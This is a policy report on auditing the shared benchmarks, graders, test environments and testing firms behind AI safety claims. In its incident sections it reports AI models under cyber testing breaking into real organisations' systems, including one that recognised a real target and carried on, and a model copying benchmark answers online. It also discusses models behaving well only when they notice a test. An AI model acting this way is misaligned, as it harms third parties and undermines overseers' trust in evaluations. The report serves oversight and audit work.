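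Two California laws signed in September 2026 provide for outside checks of AI systems but do not oblige developers to use them. The first, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems and identify suitable methods for doing so. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The second, AB 1405, creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

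Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators to work inside the most advanced developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The recommendations came out in November. Those listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include state safety standards and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, but do not specifically include placing evaluators inside companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed verification organisations would assess models continuously, have sufficient access to them and give regulators unredacted findings. Evaluators with those rights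 might not need to work inside the company.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would be able to revoke the licence of a verification organisation that lacked independence or expertise. None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

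Illinois has gone further than California on one point, since SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The requirement does not guarantee that those audits will be thorough. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded in guidelines for policymakers that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists simply to meet a legal requirement.

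New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication duties resemble California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department already makes banks and insurers check their suppliers' security, so it has some experience with the problem shared evaluation tools present.

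### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The National Law Review notes that the Accord has no penalties and sets no qualifications, methods or reporting rules for auditors. The Accord gives the government no right to choose the auditor, and companies need not publish the audit reports.

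CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to be checked. According to ITPro, OpenAI has said that its November agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the Accord.

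The FRONTIER Act would make outside checks a federal requirement. According to BillTrack50, licensed verification organisations would assess the largest developers continually, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) says the regulator would receive unredacted copies of assessment reports, which would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and for not fixing one testing method in law. Competition would reduce shared errors only if the verifiers used different tests and graders.

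The bill would also override state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If it passed in this form, the Illinois audits might never begin.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Neither appears to have happened by early December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then take over the committee (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Members of both parties sponsored the bill, so they may well reintroduce it. OpenAI supports its audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole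 bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

### Where the legal powers stop

Suppose five developers in the EU test their models on the same university's biology benchmark. The Commission can ask each developer for all the information that developer has about the test. But if the university runs the test on its own servers to keep the questions secret, the developers may have only their scores. The AI Act gives the Commission no power to make the university hand over the questions, though the Commission could have its own experts test the five models in another way.

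The company that supplies the grader may be easier to reach, because it probably offers its model in the EU and so has duties as a provider. But the Commission's power to request information from a provider is for assessing that provider's own compliance. How well its model marks another company's biology test has little to do with its compliance, so the company could reasonably object. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis for asking the five developers how they checked the grader.

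The testing firm's report should reach the AI Office, because the Code directs signatories to attach available reports from external evaluators. The firm's working papers may remain with the firm. If the firm registers as an auditor or becomes a verification organisation in California, the state will have some direct authority over it. California could use that authority to identify a careless tester, but the authority would not extend to a benchmark author whose questions the tester had used.

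Courts can sometimes demand more. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Parties to a lawsuit can usually subpoena documents from outsiders. Such subpoenas are useful after something has gone wrong, but they are a poor substitute for routine inspection.

A company can also be both developer and supplier. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators used them to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. If the law gave an overseer access only to the files behind a developer's own safety case, the overseer could miss the developer's role as a supplier.

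### How financial regulators reach shared suppliers

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when many banks came to depend on the same few technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Contracts that support important functions must give the firm and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier.

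The three European financial supervisory authorities then use the registers to identify critical suppliers. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, which firms rely on it and how many, whether those firms use it for important functions, and how easily they could replace it. The supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide whether it is critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg and a data subsidiary of the London Stock Exchange Group.

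One authority leads the oversight of each designated supplier. It can demand documents and inspect premises. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It cannot order the supplier to follow its recommendations, but if the supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

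In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then make rules for the supplier, investigate it and restrict its services. These rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

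Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US federal regulators may examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself, without first designating the company. An AI statute could treat testing firms the same way, so that an overseer entitled to inspect a developer's own evaluations could also inspect those it contracted out. This would not cover an academic whose benchmark the developer had only downloaded.

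These regimes mainly cover interruptions, security and the loss of a service. An AI regime would need a different test for designation, because a faulty grader can produce plausible scores for years, whereas customers quickly notice when a cloud provider fails. An AI overseer would need to ask how many safety claims would change if an input were wrong, as well as what would happen if that input became unavailable.

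Direct oversight could also discourage people from publishing benchmarks. A doctoral student who has put 200 questions online cannot pay lawyers to deal with an inspection, as a large cloud company can. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, address this difficulty. They require suppliers of components for those systems to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs, but they exempt free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. A similar distinction would suit safety evaluations, because it would spare most academic authors while covering the companies whose models mark the answers.

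### Clauses that would reach AI suppliers

An AI statute could combine the contract terms used in finance with direct powers over the most important suppliers. It would need clauses along these lines:

- The developer lists every outside benchmark, dataset, grading model, harness and testing firm behind a safety claim, with the version used. Without this list the overseer cannot tell which inputs are shared.
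- The developer may rely on an outside input only if the overseer can examine it. For a secret benchmark, this could mean supervised access to the questions and answers on the author's premises.
- The overseer may request information directly from suppliers without first suspecting a violation, and may use it to assess any safety case that relies on the input.
- The overseer may designate a supplier as critical, after giving it notice and a chance to reply, and may then inspect it regularly.
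- Suppliers tell the overseer and all affected developers when they discover a fault or change a test, grader or model version.
- Suppliers keep old versions for a fixed period so that an auditor can repeat an evaluation. A company that withdraws a grading model would have to preserve it for this purpose.
- The overseer protects trade secrets and unpublished questions, but no confidentiality agreement prevents a supplier from reporting a fault to it.
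- If a supplier refuses access, the developer must replace the input or show by other evidence that its claim still holds.

An audit contract could include most of these terms for suppliers willing to sign, but it cannot bind anyone who hasn't signed or give a public body the power to inspect. It may also fail where the developer has no agreement with the author of a free benchmark. In that case the last clause matters most, because it puts the burden on the developer that wants to use the score.

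For small suppliers, I expect conditions on the developer to be enough, because they place little burden on the supplier and work wherever the supplier is based. The case for direct powers is stronger for commercial testing firms and providers of widely used grading models, which have the resources to answer an inspector and may know about faults that none of their customers has noticed.

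## Mapping which tools, data and suppliers the safety cases share

An oversight body that can require developers to list their outside inputs should first combine those lists into a register of the tests, tools and suppliers behind every safety claim. Developers file their safety cases separately, but staff can sort the register by supplier to see which claims to doubt if a supplier has made a mistake.

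Over seven weeks in the summer of 2026, four competing developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. One company, Irregular, ran the test environments in all four cases. At the time, no law required a register of the tools, data and suppliers that safety cases share.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular is an Israeli start-up that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, a model has to find hidden information in a fictional company's simulated network. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure the model's full ability, so containment depends heavily on the test environment.

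The discoveries began when OpenAI (2026) disclosed an unrelated incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 July. The disclosure led Anthropic to begin checking its own cyber evaluations two days later, and it stopped running them the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six runs, all in Irregular's environments, had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI of a similar incident involving OpenAI's own models.

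| Developer | Learned of the incidents | Told the public | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review; one more in August | 30 July and 9 September | Seven runs in four incidents, the earliest in January |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | A model attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | Early August | Its Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a weakness at an unnamed company |
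| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May |

Google confirmed its incidents only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. The disclosures also prompted METR to scan its own evaluations, and by 31 August it had found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party during them (METR, 2026).

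The basic fault was an open internet connection. Anthropic had told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic believed this too, and attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It says neither company knew about the connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers. Neither account explains who opened the connection or why.

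The models' beliefs are harder to establish. In July Anthropic said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it revised this, saying it now thought their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also regretted having relied on what the models said they believed. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company, which it assumed the exercise covered. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google says its model stopped in all three cases when it realised the systems were real.

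The companies also describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traces it to one evaluation scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real web domain. Anthropic had said that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". Probably only one scenario had the name clash, but several had the open connection. If so, an auditor who accepted the single-scenario account would have checked too few runs.

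The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped the company's own test environment, which had no direct internet access, through a previously unknown software flaw. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Irregular had no part in the break-in, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) counted it among the incidents with a common vendor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another kind of incident in August. It had deliberately given models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access, and some used it in ways the institute had not authorised. An overseer that blamed one supplier for all these incidents would inspect the wrong company for some of them.

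### What each firm should declare

A firm should make one entry for each piece of evidence behind each claim. The fields below would cover most evaluations.

| Field | What the firm enters | A fault it would help to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | The exact claim, the result that would count as dangerous, and the source of that figure | Several firms copied a threshold from one mistaken paper |
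| Benchmark | Name, version and any changes | The answer key had errors that the authors later corrected |
| Datasets | Where the questions came from, and any data used to prepare the model for the test | The model had already seen the answers |
| Harness | Software version, tools, time limits and network access | The model could reach the internet |
| Grader | The program, people or model version, with the marking instructions | The grader rejected correct answers |
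| Base models | The models from which the grader, or the writer of any test data, was developed | Two graders with different names had the same weakness |
| Testing firm | The company, environment, scenario and dates | One environment was faulty for several months |
| Human baseline | Who took the test, how many, and under what conditions | Unusually skilled volunteers made the danger threshold too high |
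| Other evidence | What else supports the claim, with its own entry | Two tests that looked independent used the same questions |

A developer may have hundreds of thousands of runs, so the register can't hold the full record of each one and instead needs an identifier that leads to it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy AI testing, proposes that each record include the harness version, the network settings, the permitted targets, the model's safeguards, and whether other customers shared the environment. A contract that only promises an isolated environment doesn't help a customer find the affected runs if that promise turns out to be false.

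### Suppliers of suppliers

Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model on two outside benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. OpenAI's models escaped in July from an environment called ExploitGym. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes CyberGym as the project behind the benchmark that OpenAI's models were trying to solve. An overseer who went by names alone would miss this connection and record three unrelated tests. The connection is a good reason to ask whether the two companies' tests had any questions or errors in common, though it does not prove that they did.

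Testing firms also borrow each other's tools. ComplexDiscovery describes how the American company Frontier Security used AISI's benchmark software to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The network settings left the benchmark's online repository reachable, and Kimi copied the answers from it. Another tester using the same software with similar settings could have had the same problem. A register that listed only the testing firm would not show the link between Frontier Security's results and AISI's.

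Each supplier should therefore fill in the same form for whatever it provides. For a free academic benchmark, the developer can fill it in from the published paper. Every evaluation ultimately relies on computer chips and electricity, so the tracing has to end somewhere. It is reasonable to keep going as long as a fault could change the score without anybody noticing, and to stop where a fault would halt the test.

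### Checking the declarations

Some omissions will be unintentional, because the people who write a safety case may not know which model marked the answers. The easiest check is to have developers list their suppliers and suppliers list their customers. The overseer then queries every entry that appears on only one list. Public information can also help. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, weeks before Google confirmed its incidents.

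The overseer should also ask both companies about the settings they need to agree on, such as whether the model can reach the internet. If their answers differ, at least one company is mistaken. Both could also give the same wrong answer, so somebody has to test the environment itself even when they agree.

In a slower check, the auditor picks reported scores at random and has the firm trace each one back to the original runs. If a firm has left an input out of one score in ten, tracing 20 scores gives the auditor an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. This works only if the records still exist. SC Media's commentary warns that logs expire and that suppliers change configurations without recording which tests used them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes retaining evidence among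 its ten practices, all voluntary. The overseer would have to require firms to keep records before anyone knows which ones will matter.

Auditors can also look for identical mistakes, as congressional staff did with the walruses in the Gulf spill plans. If five developers' models all fail the same dozen questions, the answer key may be wrong. But the questions may just be hard, so the pattern is a reason to investigate, not proof of a shared input.

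### An example matrix

The overseer can then arrange the entries in a matrix with inputs as rows and firms as columns. The example below covers four inputs that companies, testers and journalists described in 2026. Each cell gives the subject of the claims that the input provides evidence for. A dash means that no connection appears in these accounts, though there may have been one.

| Input | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
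|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test environments | Cyber ability of Opus 4.6 (early version), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Cyber ability of unnamed models | Cyber ability of an unnamed Gemini model | Cyber ability of Muse Spark 1.1 |
| AISI's simulated networks | Cyber ability of Mythos 5 | Cyber ability of GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – |
| Benchmarks linked to CyberGym | Mythos 5's ability to find new software flaws | Cyber ability of the models in the July test | – | – |
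| METR's reviews | Risk of sabotage and other misaligned behaviour | Monitoring of the company's internal agents | – | – |

The METR entries come from its reviews of two Anthropic risk reports and from Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A real register would quote the exact claim in each cell and record how much weight the developer put on the test. It would also have rows for graders, human baselines and thresholds. The incident accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not identify any of these, although an error in a grader could be at least as serious as an open internet connection.

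Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have the same three outside sources of evidence about cyber ability, though three would look respectable in either safety case alone. Two of those sources were in difficulty at the same time during the summer. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tested. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer planning to replace one tester with the other would have had trouble doing so.

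### Ranking the inputs

The overseer cannot examine every input at once. An input's urgency depends more on how many claims would lose their support if it were wrong than on how widely it is used. To count those claims, staff can set aside all the evidence that relies on the input and check whether each claim still has enough support. The invented figures below show the result for a register covering five developers.

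| Input | Claims that use it | Claims that would fall without it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | 12 | 2 |
| Grading model | 9 | 6 |
| Cyber testing firm | 5 | 4 |
| Study of human test scores | 4 | 4 |

The grading model ranks first. The biology benchmark ranks last despite having the most users, because ten of the twelve claims that rely on it have other support. When inputs tie, the overseer can start with the one that supports claims about the worst harms, or the one whose errors would make models look safer than they are.

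These counts are correct only if the other evidence is independent. Suppose staff learn that, for five of the ten claims with other support, the second test reused the benchmark's questions under a new name. The number of claims that rest only on the benchmark then rises from two to seven, and the benchmark moves to the top of the ranking. Staff should expect such changes as they trace more suppliers, so they should repeat the ranking whenever the register changes.

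An outside review can also look more independent than it is. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim using only Anthropic's own report. The reviewers could find gaps in the report's reasoning, but would probably have repeated any wrong figure in it. The overseer should not count such a review as a second source for the underlying data, though it can still expose a weak method. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) mainly disputed how well the alignment assessment behind the report could detect the problem it was looking for.

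The ranking measures how much damage a fault would do, but not how likely one is. So a new, little-tested input that four claims depend on may deserve attention before an old one that six depend on.

### What a register would have revealed in 2026

Even if a register had been in force from the beginning of 2026, it might not have exposed the open connection. If neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection, both would have declared the environment isolated. If somebody at Irregular did know, the two declarations might have conflicted before the first known incident in January.

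The register would, however, have shown from the start that four rival developers were using one start-up for cyber tests. That alone would have justified an early inspection. An inspector can quickly check whether a machine can reach the internet, but searching the transcripts for the consequences is slow. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a reviewer would have to examine at least 30,000 simulations for a 95% chance of finding an incident.

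Once Anthropic had found the problem, a register would have helped the developers little, because Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic and says it notified all the relevant companies by the end of July. A register would have been much more useful to an overseer, which could have questioned OpenAI, Meta and Google as soon as it heard about Anthropic's incidents. When The Record asked in early August whether other clients were affected, Irregular declined to say. The public learned about Google on 18 September.

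According to Engadget, Google did not think its incidents warranted public disclosure, because they did the companies no harm. That judgement is defensible for Google's incidents taken alone, but they were also evidence of how far a fault at a shared supplier had spread, and Google had no duty to consider its competitors' tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, usefully distinguishes one misconfigured environment, which is a problem of managing a supplier, from four laboratories losing control of four models, which would be evidence of what models can do.

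Better records would have helped Anthropic too. Its first search used AI agents to find relevant transcripts and missed a whole set from tests with internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. If every run had carried an identifier for its environment, the company could have retrieved all of Irregular's runs by supplier and date. The register would also need to record Claude's part in the search, since Anthropic used one of its own models to judge the behaviour of others.

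It is still unclear whether the open connection changed any test scores, since neither Anthropic's July account nor those of OpenAI and Irregular address this. A model might have scored higher by looking up help online, or lower because it spent hours attacking the wrong target. With a register, the overseer could have asked all four developers which safety claims relied on tests in Irregular's environments, and whether those claims still held.

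## Auditing the inputs: benchmarks, graders, data and test environments

An overseer can use a register to decide which inputs to examine first, but not to determine whether they are sound. In 2026 several organisations examined widely used AI benchmarks and found many more faults than most users had allowed for. These benchmarks mostly test coding and mathematics, so a biology test may have a different fault rate, though it probably has the same kinds of fault.

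| Input | Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Experts review a random sample | Strong models keep failing the same question |
| Grader | People re-mark answers without seeing the grader's verdict | The grader's errors mostly go one way |
| Training data | Compare scores on published and unpublished questions | The model can recite a question or its answer |
| Harness and scoring rules | Rerun the test with other settings and rules | The score changes a great deal |
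| Test environment | Try to reach the internet and the answers from inside | An agent that does nothing passes |
| Evaluation awareness | Compare runs in which the model does and does not notice the test | It behaves well only when it notices |
| Threshold and human baseline | Trace the figure to the people who took the test | Few participants, or unusual ones |

### Test questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code to fix a reported problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI selected the problems from an older benchmark in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined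 each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that required a detail, such as a function name, that was missing from the problem description.

That figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model tended to fail. A test that rejects correct answers produces such failures, so the figure is not the fault rate of the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. Starting with failures is an efficient way to find correct answers that a test rejects, but it will not find wrong answers that a test accepts, because those look like successes. An auditor needs a random sample to estimate the overall fault rate.

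Suppose experts review 60 randomly chosen questions and find nothing wrong. If 5% of the questions were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is no more than about 5%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions checked, so 300 clean questions give a limit of about 1%. The limit is a little lower when the sample is a large part of the benchmark. If the benchmark has only 200 questions and 60 are checked and found clean, the auditor can say with the same confidence that at most eight, or 4%, are faulty.

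This arithmetic covers only the faults that reviewers can recognise. Three engineers had already reviewed each of the 82 faulty problems in 2024. If reviewers miss half of all faults, the true fault rate could be up to about 10% even when they find none in 60 questions. An auditor can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by including some questions with known faults without telling them.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated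 that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it, so any firm that had followed it would have switched from one faulty benchmark to another.

Both reviews began with the filter's list, so neither figure includes faults that the filter missed. The engineers also found more tests that let incomplete solutions pass, identifying them in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This difference matters to an overseer because a developer reviewing a test of its own models has more reason to look for faults that lower the score than for faults that raise it.

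In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found many faults that raise scores. In seven benchmarks, a task could be impossible, or an agent could pass without having the ability the task was meant to test. Seven had marking that did not reliably show whether an agent had succeeded. One benchmark, τ-bench, includes requests that an airline agent ought to refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat one built on GPT-4o. When the researchers applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of cyberattack skills, they removed a 33-percentage-point overestimate of agents' performance.

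An auditor can run a do-nothing agent on any benchmark at almost no cost. The opposite check is to submit the official solutions, which should all pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

### How one fault clears every firm

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how faults in a shared benchmark can lower models' scores. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total (Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes). Scores rose across the board, but the models' rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath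 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement.

The faulty version would have worked almost as well for finding out which model was best, but a safety case usually depends on the score itself. The invented benchmark below rejects correct answers on one task in five, the same error rate as the grader in the biological example. A score of 50% would count as dangerous.

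| Firm | Score with a sound test | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 42% |
| B | 55% | 44% |
| C | 57% | 46% |
| D | 60% | 48% |
| E | 61% | 49% |

All five reported scores are under the threshold and in the right order, so comparing the firms would not reveal a problem. Any model with a real score between 50% and 62.5% would pass in the same way.

An auditor could find the fault quickly by checking a random sample of tasks. If 12 of 60 sampled tasks are broken, the share in the whole benchmark is probably between 12% and 32%. Firm D's real score is then between 54% and 71%, assuming that the broken tasks are about as hard as the rest. That whole range is above the threshold, so the overseer can reject D's claim before anyone repairs the benchmark. Firm A's range, 47% to 61%, includes the threshold, so the overseer would need a larger sample or a corrected test to decide.

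### Graders

The basic check on a grader is to have people mark a sample of the answers it graded, without seeing its verdicts or knowing which model wrote each answer. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for AI models that process speech, used this method on 500 answers.

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The people and the grader agreed on 454 answers, or 90.8%. Given how often each used the two labels, they would have agreed about 51.2% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (90.8 − 51.2) ÷ (100 − 51.2), or 0.81. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

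Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If 95 answers in 100 are safe, a grader that calls everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time, but it misses every dangerous answer and its kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures. It also found that AI graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better with explicit material such as violence.

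An auditor should also count the errors in each direction, which kappa does not show. The *SARSteer* grader labeled 43 safe answers unsafe and three unsafe answers safe, so it overstated the danger. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights, found that three grading models, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Without worked examples in its instructions, Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm. A shared grader with this bias would make every firm's model look safer than it was.

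People also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement an auditor can reasonably demand. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people marked 90 answers, with two people marking each answer. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the AI grader. If human markers disagree much more than this, the marking instructions may be at fault.

A grader that is accurate on one firm's answers may still be inaccurate on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested AI graders on answers to adversarial prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The graders' performance fell close to chance when the model, the type of attack or the subject differed from those used to validate them. Adversarial prompts can produce garbled answers, so grading them is probably harder than comparing laboratory advice with a reference answer. Even so, the auditor should re-mark a sample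 of answers from every firm that uses the grader. A second AI grader is a weak substitute for human markers, since different models can make the same mistakes.

Automatic tests need the same treatment. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each piece, and METR adjusted for their strictness by including the original human fixes. According to The Decoder, the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed. Some of the rejected code may still have worked, because maintainers also reject code for being untidy. An auditor has to ask whether such defects matter to the claim being audited, since untidy code that can break into a bank is still dangerous.

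### Contamination

OpenAI also tested whether models had been trained on SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per problem to prompt three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to reveal details of it. Each could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some problems. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone.

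If a model can recite a question, that is good evidence that it saw the question in training. But a model can benefit from training on a question without remembering the wording, so failure to recite it proves little. Auditors therefore also compare scores on published questions with scores on held-out questions that the developer has never had.

METR's time-horizon tests show why a result recalculated without public tasks needs careful reading. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of problems about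 optimising AI systems, which Opus 4.6 seems to be good at in general. METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can change the result.

The comparison showed a real difference between the two sets of tasks but not its cause. Pairing each public task with a private one that tested the same skill at the same difficulty would have been more informative. If one model then scored worse on the private versions, that would be suspicious, especially if other models did equally well on both. If every model scored worse, the private versions might be harder, or every developer might have trained on the public ones.

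### Harness and scoring rules

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got very different scores with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At the "low" reasoning effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

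OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake too and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

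ARC Prize has good reasons to publish both figures. The standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, since anyone misusing the model may have those features. If five firms all used the same plain harness, they could all understate their models' abilities.

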